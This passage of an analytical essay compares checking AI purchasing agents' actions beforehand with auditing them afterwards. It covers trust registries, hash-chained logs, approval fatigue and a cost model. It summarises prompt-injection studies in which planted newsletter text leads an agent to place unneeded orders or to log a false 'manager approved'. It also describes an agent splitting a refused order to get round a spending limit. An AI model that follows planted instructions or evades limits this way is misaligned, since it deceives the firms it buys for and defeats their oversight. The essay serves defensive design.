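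Human approval worked better when it came after the task-specific rules, but only for some actions. Sending the most severe actions to a person made no difference, because the rules had already blocked the severe attacks, and it gave reviewers about one request for every three tasks. Requiring approval for less serious actions whenever the agent had read untrusted text cut a compromised agent's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and gave reviewers 0.57 requests per task. Firm A might likewise benefit more from reviewing small orders placed after the agent reads an outside email than from having a manager confirm every large order.

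No person took part in these tests. Aljumaily and colleagues themselves chose the numbers in the formula for human reviewers, although they cite interviews in which security analysts described burnout and the burden of checking alarms. They had assumed another formula for how readily models obey planted instructions, and measurements on a real model contradicted it. The reviewer formula could be just as wrong. The finding that repeated requests weaken a human check seems more reliable than any of the percentages, because it holds even for a reviewer who never tires.

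### Valid actions refused

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* proposes measuring wrong refusals as the share of valid requests that a system denies, quarantines or degrades too far to be useful. Few of the experiments report a similar measure.

Every request in APort Vault came from an attack, so the 99.3% of calls that OAP allowed at Levels 2 to 4 doesn't show how it treats honest customers. Uchibeke makes the same point and doesn't present the figure as a measure of accuracy. Donno and colleagues report that their checks accepted all 400 harmless runs, but those runs repeated one reimbursement in four configurations.

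Kodathala tested a rule that allowed payments only to known recipients, using a set of banking tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents' resistance to planted instructions. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% on both models tested because the rule blocked one legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Since a single payment accounted for 20 points, the percentage was probably based on only about five tasks, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

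The attack success rate in that test was already zero on both models without any defence, so the gateway couldn't lower it. The gateway did block seven calls that would have served the attacker. Only one model completed any tasks under attack, and its completion rate fell from 60% to 40% with the gateway. Kodathala concedes that the gateway made things worse overall for that model on this test.

Firm A would have the same problem when its agent first orders from a new supplier. A list of known suppliers stops the agent from paying a fraudster, but it also blocks the first order to an honest supplier until someone adds that supplier to the list.

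In the experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, the larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks both without a defence and with the task-specific rules. Each group had only 78 runs, so the rules could still reduce completion by about six percentage points. A loss of that size would hold up about six of every 100 valid orders Firm A places.

The smaller model completed 71% of ordinary tasks with the rules and 50% without them. When nothing stopped it, it made unauthorised calls in 40% of ordinary runs. Blocking those calls helped it finish the job, so refusals can be useful for an unreliable agent even when nobody is attacking.

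None of these figures includes refusals caused by problems specific to registries, such as a mistyped identifier, an outage or an outdated saved `false`. These could easily outnumber the refusals caused by strict rules, and only a trial between real trading partners would show how often they occur.

### Replication and commercial interest

Nobody appears to have independently replicated the OAP contest or APort Vault. Kodathala tested a parameter-only policy that imitates OAP's approach, but used different attacks and software, so the results neither confirm nor refute Uchibeke's.

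Uchibeke, whose company develops OAP, designed, ran and analysed both studies himself, but APort Vault includes precautions against bias. Software counts failures from the transfers the simulated bank carried out, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded. Uchibeke also filed the analysis plan before the run finished, released the evaluations with the scoring code, and invites others to repeat the work.

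Other researchers can therefore recompute most of the totals, including the 140 and the 0. They can't check the reasons for the 187 refusals, because the released data omit them. Uchibeke also withheld the software that ran the contest, which makes it harder to find any flaw in the simulated bank or in how the attacks reached the models. The plan was for people to label about 300 evaluations to check the AI judges used for auditing, but Uchibeke reports that this was not finished.

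Kodathala also tested his own system and published the code. Aljumaily and colleagues had no product to sell. They had two people label samples of the results, and the second did so without seeing the software's verdicts or the first person's labels. The second person agreed with the software on 199 of 200 attacks about whether the model had proposed the attacker's call. Of the three measurements, theirs was checked most carefully but used the weakest models.

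## What auditing after the act can establish

Suppose Friday's order went through. Firm A withdrew the agent's permission on Thursday, but nobody entered the change until Monday, so the registry returned `true` and Supplier B shipped the 400 bearings. In November Firm A disputes the $4,600 invoice, and the two firms call in an auditor.

Auditors examine records of past actions to determine whether each action complied with a stated rule and, if not, who is answerable. The result depends on the rule, because the same order can comply with one rule and break another. Friday's shipment complied with Supplier B's rule, which is to ship only if the registry returns `true`, but Friday's order broke Firm A's rule that the agent may not order once the firm has withdrawn its permission.

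### Logging, monitoring and debugging

Both firms' software already writes logs, which are lists of events that a program records as it runs. If the ordering system crashes, a developer debugs it by reading the log to find the faulty line of code, and stops when the program works again. Monitoring means watching events as they arrive, so that someone can step in when, say, the agent places ten orders in an hour. Neither debugging nor monitoring requires anyone to decide whether the agent had permission.

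In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) complains that companies commonly treat an audit record as an ordinary log with a compliance label. Programmers add ordinary log entries wherever and in whatever format they choose, and anyone with access can usually edit them later. Tallam wants every decision to produce a record with the same fields, protected against undetected changes. The record's reader may be a regulator who examines it long afterwards and can see only part of the system.

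A log line such as "09:05 order 88213 OK" would be enough for a developer, but the auditor in November could not tell from it who ordered what, or on whose authority.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Software that buys machine parts is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the two firms would probably have to agree in their contract on what each records.

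### What the record has to contain

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as five items, *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), and each item needs its own evidence.

| Item | Evidence for Friday's order | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | The tool call, quantity, price and order number | The auditor knows that the agent ordered something, but not what |
| *c*, the context | Earlier attempts, refusals, retries and approvals | A retry that dodged a limit looks like a normal order |
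| *ν*, the verdict | The rule, the registry's reply and the date of the withdrawal | The auditor can't decide whether the order complied |
| *r*, the responsible parties | The employee, the agent and any sub-agent | Only the last program in the chain is visible |
| *σ*, the protection of the record | Hashes and signatures | Either firm could have edited the evidence |

The context of a purchase is easy to overlook. Suppose Supplier B refuses a $9,000 order for shaft couplings, and the agent then places two orders of $4,500 each. A record of completed orders would show two purchases, each within the $5,000 limit. An auditor would also need to see the refusal to tell that the agent had split the order to get round the limit.

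A log can record every relevant action and still omit details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues use separate measures for the share of relevant actions a log records and the share of necessary details it keeps for each action. If Supplier B logs all 200 of the agent's calls but keeps only one of the five necessary details for each call, its log scores 100% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

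Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on information that is absent from every entry that could have supplied it, nobody can decide from the record whether an action complied. More entries of the same kind don't help, so even a million order records can't make up for a missing withdrawal date. The result covers rules that software can check mechanically. A rule such as "don't disclose anything that could identify a customer" needs judgement as well as complete records.

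Tallam's record includes the specific policy clauses that applied, to show which rule produced a decision, and the full chain of delegation behind the agent. It also includes a report from each enforcement point on whether it carried out the decision. Without these reports, an auditor could mistake a refusal that the ordering system ignored for one that it enforced.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) ties effects to decisions more tightly by requiring each record of an action that changed something to point to the signed decision that allowed it. The record of an order that bypassed the check would have no valid decision to point to.

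Supplier B's record of Friday's order might combine these ideas as follows:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-02T09:05:03Z",
  "agent": "purchasing-agent-7",
  "on_behalf_of": "employee-31",
  "order": { "part": "bearing", "quantity": 400, "usd": 4600 },
  "registry_reply": { "authorized": true, "at": "2026-10-02T09:05:01Z" },
  "rules_applied": ["registry-true", "max-5000-usd"],
  "decision": "allow",
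  "effect": "created order 88213",
  "previous_hash": "9f2c...",
  "signature": "41ab..."
}
```

The auditor needs the saved reply because the registry would now return `false` to a question about that Friday. With it, the auditor can establish that Supplier B followed its own rule. To establish that the agent had lost its permission, the auditor needs Firm A's staff records, which Supplier B has never seen. The shared order number lets the auditor match those records with Supplier B's. Nian and colleagues list joint audits like this, where each party holds only part of the evidence, among the unsolved problems.

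### Hash chains and signed receipts

Firm A may suspect that Supplier B rewrote its record in November to win the dispute. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each record's hash is computed from its own contents and the hash before it:

```text
h1 = hash(record 1)
h2 = hash(record 2, h1)
h3 = hash(record 3, h2)
```

If someone changes the price in record 2, the stored h2 no longer matches. Removing a record from the middle or swapping two records also breaks the chain.

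But whoever runs the log can recompute every hash from record 2 onwards, leaving no visible break in the chain. They can also cut off the most recent records, since nothing follows them. Supplier B can rule out both by sending Firm A the latest hash every evening. If Supplier B later changed or removed a record covered by one of those hashes, the new chain would conflict with the hash Firm A holds.

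Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection for a record. At level 0, anyone with access can edit the record undetected. Level 1 allows new entries but no deletions or reordering, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

Supplier B's signature on its own log does not prove the log is accurate, because Supplier B could sign a false version too. A signed record is stronger evidence when the other firm holds it, because that firm could not have forged the signature. Supplier B can sign a receipt for each order and give it to Firm A, and Firm A's registry can sign each reply it sends to Supplier B.

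The protection begins only when someone applies it. If Supplier B signs an ordinary log in November, an auditor can later check whether anyone has changed it since then, but not whether anyone changed it in October. Tallam notes that a firm that deletes old records must keep enough of the hashes to verify the rest, or accept that nobody can check records from before a certain date.

Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, tested their prototype with records they had altered, reordered or deleted, and with actions that bypassed the check. In 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, the software rejected every tampered record and no genuine one. They point out that this follows from the construction and confirms only that the mechanism works. Checking and recording added about 2.7 milliseconds, which lengthened a very simple action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds but a batch of 50 parallel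 actions by only 4.4%. The record of a typical run of eight events was 1.1 kilobytes after compression. Also saving everything the model read could make it 10 to 100 times larger.

### What an intact log leaves open

An unbroken chain shows that nobody has changed the records in it. It can't show that every order produced a record. Rhodes and Kang treat complete recording as an assumption about how a firm runs its systems, and they put it into their formula for an attacker's chance of passing off a violation as a valid record:

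```text
attacker's chance ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock
```

The "negligible" term is the chance of breaking the signatures or hashes. The other three terms are the chances that an effect goes unrecorded (`ε_tc`), that an action depended on an input nobody declared (`ε_dep`) and that the recorder's clock runs out of order (`ε_clock`). If the chance of an unrecorded effect is one in 1,000, stronger cryptography won't lower it.

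Good design can make missing records less likely. In Rhodes and Kang's architecture, a single component holds the credentials for making lasting changes, and it must get a signed acknowledgement from the log before it makes one. Supplier B could set up its order database this way. Changes could still go unrecorded if those credentials leaked, or if a sales clerk could type orders straight into the database. Complete records, like reliable refusals, therefore depend on complete mediation, which means that every change has to go through the controlling component.

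A missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened. Tallam gives each record identifiers that link it to related ones, so the auditor can at least see that a sub-agent's record should exist. The evidence that remains may still limit what the sub-agent could have done. If its only credential allowed it to read catalogues, it can't have used that credential to place an order.

Tallam tested this kind of reconstruction on 1,000 synthetic workflows, and it never left out an action that had happened. A second result is hard to interpret because the paper reports as a success that the reconstruction never shrank, but by Tallam's definition the list of possible actions should narrow as more records become available.

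A sound record can also contain a false statement. If planted text leads the agent to write "manager approved" in an order note, the signed log shows that the agent wrote it, but not that a manager approved the order. An action can also comply with the permissions and still be unwise. The order for 400 unneeded bearings in the newsletter case would leave a record with no violations, and Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a harmful action can pass every one of their checks if the permission is badly chosen.

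Working out why the agent ordered them is harder still. Rhodes and Kang save the inputs to each step so that an auditor can replay the run, but replay works only if the same inputs always produce the same output. At least one hosted model fell far short of this consistency in Zhou's replay tests. With such a model, the auditor would have the newsletter and the order but might be unable to reproduce the step between them.

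### Evidence before, during and after a run

Nian and colleagues sort audit tools by when they operate. "Detect" tools inspect code before deployment, "enforce" tools check and record actions as they happen, and "recover" tools reconstruct events afterwards. Most of the evidence has to come from "enforce" tools, because inspecting code can't reveal what an agent will do and reconstruction can't restore details that nobody saved.

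For the first stage, Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and counted 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without validating it. The researchers use these security flaws as a stand-in for gaps in auditability. The count may also be too high. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and a newer version of the scanner classed 615 of its 680 raw findings on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, as likely false positives.

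The second-stage tool, Aegis, is itself a pre-execution check. It allows, blocks or holds each tool call and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Its records identify the program that made a call but not everyone further up the chain of requests, so they might not reveal that an intern had asked for the bearings.

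For the third stage, Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test with all identifying labels removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, which is too unreliable to hold anyone responsible, although other methods reached at most about 4%. The method also can't determine whether an action was permitted, and it works only if someone built the signal in beforehand.

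Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves and have not yet used them for a complete audit of any system. Their measurements are good evidence that useful records can be produced with little overhead, but no one has yet measured how often an auditor could reach a sound verdict from those records.

### Permitting first and reviewing later

Some systems are designed to rely on review after the act. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes an employee who comes in early to print a proposal and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. Only the administrator, who is absent, has the rights to fix it. A system that strictly enforced those rights would avoid a small risk but make the employee miss the proposal's deadline.

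Povey calls actions legitimate if the rules allow them, dangerous if the rules forbid them, and questionable if they exceed a person's normal rights but may be reasonable. "Optimistic" access control blocks dangerous actions but lets questionable ones through and records them, so that an administrator can later undo any that were unjustified.

The scheme still checks several things in advance. The system must authenticate the user, and an administrator must have authorised that user to run the program. The program must come with a certified way to return the data to a valid state, which Povey calls a compensating transaction. It must also write everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action to an append-only log. These checks establish that someone can trace and undo the action, but not whether it was appropriate.

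Restoring changed files, as Povey's prototype did, is fairly easy, but no compensating transaction can recall a sent email. Povey sees more use for optimistic control in urgent, collaborative work such as health care, and recommends strict control for accounting and finance, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience.

Povey also assumes that users are generally trustworthy and that questionable actions are rare. Neither assumption fits an AI agent well, because planted text can mislead it and it can make thousands of calls a day. I would limit the optimistic approach to work such as drafting orders, where undoing a mistake takes almost no effort.

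### Emergency overrides in hospitals

Hospitals use a similar arrangement called "break the glass", after the pane that covers a fire alarm. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes the dilemma behind it, which is that too little access stops people from doing their jobs and too much makes breaches more likely. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need a record that the normal rules would not let them open.

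Under *Fact sheet 14*, a Norwegian guide to access control in health care, a hospital may let authorised staff grant themselves access when they need it. Staff must document the reason, and the hospital must follow up every case as a departure from normal procedure. If the patient's life or health is at stake, staff may open information the patient had asked to keep closed.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs. Staff used such overrides so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. The logs had also grown too large to search easily for misuse.

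Reviewing every use of the override quickly becomes impractical. If staff at a hospital used it 500 times a day and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 42 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than five people. If reviewers instead read a random 2% of cases, someone who misused the override ten times would have about an 82% chance of having none of those cases reviewed.

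Frequent overrides can also mean that the normal rules don't fit the work. If nurses on one ward use an override to open the same kind of record every day, the hospital should probably give them ordinary access to those records. The remaining overrides would then be few enough for someone to read.

### Months between an act and its discovery

Even a complete log has no effect until someone examines it. Nian and colleagues define "audit detection latency" as the time from a violation to the earliest moment when the record is sufficient to establish it. For Friday's order, the record became sufficient on Monday, when Firm A entered the withdrawal, so the latency was three days. But the auditor did not arrive until November. A firm could therefore report a short latency and still discover its breaches months late.

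A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how long the wait can be. The access happened in June, OpenAI discovered it in August, and the Australian government received notice in September.

The wait had two parts, and firms can shorten each separately. Firm A and Supplier B could agree to notify each other within 24 hours of finding a breach, but that would not help if neither was looking for one. They could also run software every night to compare the past week's orders with Firm A's permissions. That check would have flagged Friday's order on Monday night, when Firm A could probably still have sent the bearings back.

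## Checking before the act compared with auditing after it

A nightly comparison helps with bearings because Firm A can still send them back. If the agent had emailed Firm A's stock records to a competitor instead, finding the breach that night would not have helped.

People who argue for checking first usually start from cases like this. They add that agents act faster than anyone can review them, that a check can recognise a bad action when an agent attempts it, and that firms can tolerate the delays and wrong refusals. These claims hold only for some actions.

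### Harm that nobody can undo

How easily a firm can reverse an action depends mostly on the type of action. *Response to Consultation* is Erik P's reply, as an individual, to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. A paper attached to the reply notes that reversal is well established for financial transactions, rare for emails and publications, and nonexistent for physical movements. He recommends that the system refuse irreversible actions whenever it can't complete the check. Minor reversible actions could go ahead on a saved approval, provided that the approval expires and the system then checks again.

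Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* describes an August 2025 attack on users of Drift, a sales chat agent that companies had connected to their customer records. The attackers stole Drift's access tokens and copied data from more than 700 organisations. Revoking the tokens could stop further copying but not recover the data already taken.

A check before each request might not have stopped them either. According to Kovalsky, who works for the security company Netskope, the tokens allowed far more than any one of Drift's tasks required. Blocking a request matters most when the harm would be permanent, but a check can block it only if someone has kept the permissions narrow.

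### Agents that outrun reviewers

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They propose measuring how many minutes a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Agents act in milliseconds, so they can do a lot of damage even if the weakness is contained within a few minutes. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* likewise argues that logging and monitoring are essential but don't control an agent's behaviour.

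This is a strong argument against relying on human reviewers, but a weaker one against auditing in general, because software can review actions too. A program at Firm A could compare each completed order with the agent's permissions within seconds, and a parts order usually waits in the warehouse for hours. Speed is a reason to check first mainly when an action takes effect immediately, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

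Speed also worsens the fatigue of people who have to approve each action. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares this fatigue to that in attacks where a thief keeps sending someone login prompts until the person taps "approve" to make the prompts stop.

### What a monitor can recognise

A check can refuse an action only if the action breaks its rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program run and halting it before a violation. Such a monitor has information about what has happened so far and what the program is about to do, but not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

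Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at an identifiable step and no later step can undo it. "No order above $5,000" is a safety property. So is "No email to outsiders after the agent has read the stock records", because the monitor can record that the agent read them. Basin (2012) confirms that access rules based on past actions are safety properties.

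"Supplier B must eventually refund returned parts" is not a safety property, because at any moment the refund may still come. "The stock records must not influence the price the agent offers" is not one either, because checking it requires comparing this run with another in which the records were different. The monitor has only one run to check, so it can't make that comparison, and neither can an auditor who has only the record of that run.

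Basin refines the result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. Suppose the contract gives Supplier B 30 days to refund returned parts. A violation now happens at a definite moment, but a monitor that can only refuse actions can't stop the deadline from passing. On day 31, an auditor can establish that Supplier B missed it. A monitor that can also act could enforce the rule, for instance by issuing the refund itself on the last day.

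#### Ten orders for $4,900

Suppose Firm A's agent places one order for $4,900 on each of ten working days, for a total of $49,000. Every order is below the $5,000 limit, and each day's spending is far below the $25,000 daily limit in Uchibeke's sample permit. The head of purchasing had meant to spend no more than $40,000 that month but never wrote this down. The registry correctly returns `true` all ten times.

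If Firm A had stated the budget, software could have enforced it with what Schneider calls a security automaton, a simple machine whose state changes with each action. Here the state is the amount spent so far:

```text
spent = 0
for each order this month:
    if spent + amount > 40000:
        refuse
    else:
        spent = spent + amount
        allow
```

This automaton allows eight orders, which come to $39,200, and refuses the ninth, which would bring the total to $44,100. If the agent also buys from other suppliers, Firm A has to run the automaton, since Supplier B can't see those orders.

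If Firm A had no stated budget, even a monitor with a record of all its orders would have no rule for refusing the ninth. An auditor couldn't call that order a breach of the written rules either, but she could show the total to the head of purchasing, who would see the problem at once.

Even with the budget in place, the automaton has to allow the first eight orders, because each is acceptable when it arrives. If the agent was buying parts for a machine that needs all ten orders, Firm A would have $39,200 of parts but couldn't build the machine. To avoid this, a person or program would have to examine the whole purchasing plan before the first order.

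### The cost of a check

Running a check adds little delay; in the published tests, most decisions took well under a tenth of a second. Wrong refusals can be a much bigger burden, and so can the work of deciding what the agent may do.

In joint guidance published in May 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain tell organisations to list exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to revisit the list as this changes. Kovalsky claims that few US agencies could produce such a list on demand. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites an analysis by the security company Kiteworks in which 63% of organisations could not limit their agents to a stated purpose, and 60% could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent. These claims come from companies that sell products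 to fix such problems, as Zuplo itself warns about the Kiteworks figures, so the problems may be less widespread than claimed.

Firm A has less to do than a government department because its agent has one job and a few tools, but nobody wrote down the budget.

### What hindsight adds

The strongest reason to audit is that some breaches become visible only later. For example, a total may build up over two weeks, or a clerk may enter a withdrawal after the weekend. A check before the act is limited to the facts available at the time, whereas an auditor can wait for the rest.

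An audit can catch a bad action only if the action looks different from good ones in the record. The joint guidance gives the example of a confused deputy with too many permissions. Because the agent acts under a trusted identity, the system produces "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection" (quoted by Zuplo). An action can therefore pass both the earlier check and the later audit because the agent is trusted and has the permissions it needs.

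Software that looks for unusual behaviour needs time to learn what is usual. Guidance summarised by Help Net Security recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules for an agent, because agents' traffic doesn't resemble people's. The riskiest agents go through this process first, but they keep running during it. Once the rules are ready, someone still has to act on the detections, which can take months, as it did in the Medicare case.

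Audits also let good work continue. A check might wrongly refuse 1% of valid orders, while an audit stops none. A wrong refusal costs almost nothing if the agent can correct a mistyped part number a second later, but it can cost many times the price of the bearings if it stops a production line.

### Whom the prospect of an audit deters

A purchasing clerk who knows that someone will read the accounts is less likely to buy from her cousin at double the price. The prospect of an audit doesn't deter an AI agent in the same way, because the agent has no job to lose and pays no fine, and the model run that placed an order may have ended weeks before the audit.

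Firm A could add "an auditor will review your orders" to the agent's instructions, which might change what the model does. But according to the guidance from Amazon and SANS, instructions can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". For example, an attacker could plant text in a newsletter to convince the agent that the audit has been cancelled.

The people and companies around the agent do have something to lose. If Firm A expects to pay for unwanted orders, it has a reason to lower the limit, record its budget and withdraw permissions on time. The threat of an audit therefore affects the agent mainly by prompting people to improve the checks on it.

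Auditing after the act works only if the auditor can establish who was responsible. Erik P describes responsibility for an agent as spread across the model's developer, the companies that adapt it, the firm that deploys it and the user. Each has a reason to leave the risk to the others. FedScoop points out that when an agent uses an employee's login, the log may show the account but not whether the employee or the agent acted. An employee who can blame the agent has less to fear from an audit.

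Erik P expects insurers to help. He writes that insurers in aviation and industrial systems already make cover conditional on documented configurations and controls that can be verified. An insurer might likewise charge Firm A less if the firm can show that every order is checked before it is placed. He has a professional interest in this, since he holds patent applications on systems for verifying consent.

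### Prior regulation and later liability

Lawyers and economists have long debated when to prevent harm with rules and when to make people pay for it afterwards. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine which works better.

| Condition | Which it favours | How it applies to Firm A's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The people carrying out an activity know more about its risks than the regulator | Liability | Firm A knows which parts it needs, and Supplier B doesn't |
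| Those who cause harm could not pay for all of it | Regulation | The agent's owner may be a company with almost no assets |
| Those who cause harm may never face a lawsuit | Regulation | A shared login or a chain of sub-agents hides who was responsible |
| Administration costs money | Liability | Courts deal only with cases of harm, while a regulator has to supervise the careful as well as the careless |

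Shavell wrote about state regulation and lawsuits, so the conditions apply to Supplier B's software only by analogy. Automation also weakens the point about administrative costs. An inspector's visit is expensive, but a software check costs a fraction of a cent, so a firm can afford to check every order to catch a careless one.

Shavell worried that a regulator would set standards for firms it understood poorly. With a trust registry, however, Firm A writes the permission because it knows the agent's job, and Supplier B only enforces it. Supplier B would face Shavell's problem if it tried to judge for itself whether Firm A needed 400 bearings.

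When firms can't always pay and regulators don't know enough, each method fails in some cases that the other handles, and Shavell concluded that using both often makes sense.

### A worked example with invented figures

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. The figures are invented, and only the comparisons between them are of interest. The average cost per action is:

```text
with a check:                  c + p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fB
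with an audit of every action: a + pH(1 − qr)
```

| Letter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of checking one action | $0.001 |
| *a* | Cost of auditing one action | $0.05 |
| *p* | Chance that an action is bad | 0.001 |
| *H* | Harm from a bad action | $10,000 |
| *d* | Share of bad actions that the check refuses | 0.95 |
| *f* | Share of good actions that the check refuses | 0.01 |
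| *B* | Value lost when the check refuses a good action | $5 |
| *q* | Chance that the audit detects a bad action | 0.9 |
| *r* | Share of the harm that the firm recovers after detection | 0.8 |

With no control at all, the average cost is *pH*, or $10 per action. With the check, it has three parts:

```text
cost of checking          0.001
bad actions let through   0.001 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 0.500
good actions refused      0.999 × 0.01 × 5      = 0.050
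total                     about $0.55
```

With the audit, the firm pays $0.05 for the review and recovers 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the harm on average. The remaining 28% of $10 is $2.80, so the audit costs $2.85 in total, about five times as much as the check.

This result is easy to reverse. If the audit detects 99% of bad actions and the firm recovers 98% of the harm, the audit costs only $0.35. Running costs hardly affect the comparison, because checking and wrong refusals together cost about $0.051 per action and auditing costs $0.050. The result depends mainly on whether the check refuses a larger share of the harm (*d*) than the audit recovers (*qr*). With these figures, the audit is cheaper once *qr* exceeds about 95%.

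The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Check | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.55 | $2.85 |
| The firm can't recover any harm (*r* = 0) | $0.55 | $10.05 |
| A wrong refusal costs $500 (*B* = 500) | $5.50 | $2.85 |
| The check recognises only half of bad actions (*d* = 0.5) | $5.05 | $2.85 |
| A bad action does only $1 of harm (*H* = 1) | $0.05 | $0.05 |

If no harm is recoverable, as with the leaked stock records, the audit costs five cents more than doing nothing, however good it is at detection. The check loses its advantage once *B* exceeds about $235, as it does when a wrong refusal stops a production line. For harmless actions such as catalogue searches, neither control is worthwhile, since doing nothing costs a tenth of a cent.

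Five cents per action pays for six seconds of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour, so in the model, software does most of the reviewing. If a person spent five minutes on each action, the review would cost $2.50 and the total would rise to $5.30.

The prospect of an audit might also make people more careful, which would lower *p*. But bad actions would have to fall by about 82% for the audit alone to cost less than the check does at the original *p*. That is a lot to expect of people who can influence the agent only indirectly.

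The model also treats each bad action as a separate accident, but they can come in bursts because an attacker who controls an agent will keep going. A firm that audits nightly might then recover the first loss but miss the chance to prevent the next 500. Averages also hide the worst case. A firm that could not survive a single $10 million loss would sensibly pay more than the average loss for a control that prevents it.

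### Using a check and an audit together

In the model, a firm that uses both pays for both, but the audit can recover part of the harm from bad actions that the check lets through:

```text
with both: c + a + p(1 − d)H(1 − qr) + (1 − p)fB = about $0.24
```

That is less than half the cost of the check alone, but it assumes the audit detects 90% of the bad actions that got past the check, which is optimistic. Those actions passed because they looked permitted, so they probably look permitted in the log too. If the audit detects only 30% of them, using both costs about $0.48, still slightly less than the check alone.

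Banks have combined checking before the act with auditing after it for decades. In Erik P's example, someone uses a Citibank card to withdraw $200 from a Bank of America machine on a Saturday. Before the machine pays out, separate systems confirm the customer's identity, the state of the account and the relationship between the banks. On Monday, the banks settle the debt using the record of the withdrawal.

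The check produces that record as a by-product, which is why Nian and colleagues don't treat enforcement and auditing as competing approaches. But a check doesn't automatically save its evidence. They cite two earlier tools, AgentSpec and AGrail, that control an agent's actions as it runs but keep the history only in memory, leaving no lasting record for an auditor.

Erik P proposes a signed receipt with a reason code for every blocked request, because a series of refusals can be the first sign that someone has taken control of an agent.

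Audits in turn improve the rules. After an auditor adds up the ten $4,900 orders, Firm A can write the $40,000 budget into the agent's permissions, and next month the software will refuse the ninth order. If corrections like this raised *d* from 0.95 to 0.98, the cost of the check would fall from $0.55 to $0.25 per action. Firm A can also review the refusals. If half of them are valid orders from a new factory, it can add the factory to the permissions so that its staff no longer have to deal with those refusals.

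A check and an audit can also miss the same error. If nobody has entered a withdrawal in the registry, an audit that compares orders with the registry finds nothing wrong either. The auditor needs a source that the check didn't use, such as the payroll.

### What official bodies ask for

The official documents mostly call for both checking before an act and auditing after it. In its February 2026 concept paper (Booth et al.), NIST asked the public how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to limit its access when nobody can fully predict what it will need. Under a separate heading, NIST asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that the party behind an action can't credibly deny it later. The paper doesn't rank these aims. Its list of standards under consideration includes OAuth and MCP but not TRQP.

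The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by one of the paper's writers, puts the number of formal responses at more than 600. NIST has since published a summary of them on a new resource hub. It has also dropped fixed deadlines and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre that runs the project. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now have to write in place of "AI".)

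NIST drew on the same comments for its August blog post, which criticises four habits that weaken both checks and audits: sharing passwords with agents, giving them keys that last too long, granting them too much access and relying too heavily on human approval. NIST recommends existing standards for most of these problems and mentions AuthZEN as a way to query decision points, but again does not mention TRQP.

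*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and any check before the act depends on that separation. They also require a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology don't yet meet every principle.

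The principles go further than the first phase in the concept paper because they cover consumer agents as well as those inside a company. FedScoop reports that in September NIST's centre outlined a first demonstration in software development. More demonstrations and a practice guide are to follow, so NIST has yet to show how a supplier should check another firm's purchasing agent.

NIST has also worked on what to do when controls fail, publishing ten practices on 16 October with the US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists minimal access, ways to block or shut down an agent quickly, and independent external auditors among them.

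The practices define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies. This could cover the ten $4,900 orders if they were significant enough, even though no software check could have applied a budget that nobody had stated. The newsletter order would probably fall outside the definition, because the agencies treat an action caused by planted text as instructed.

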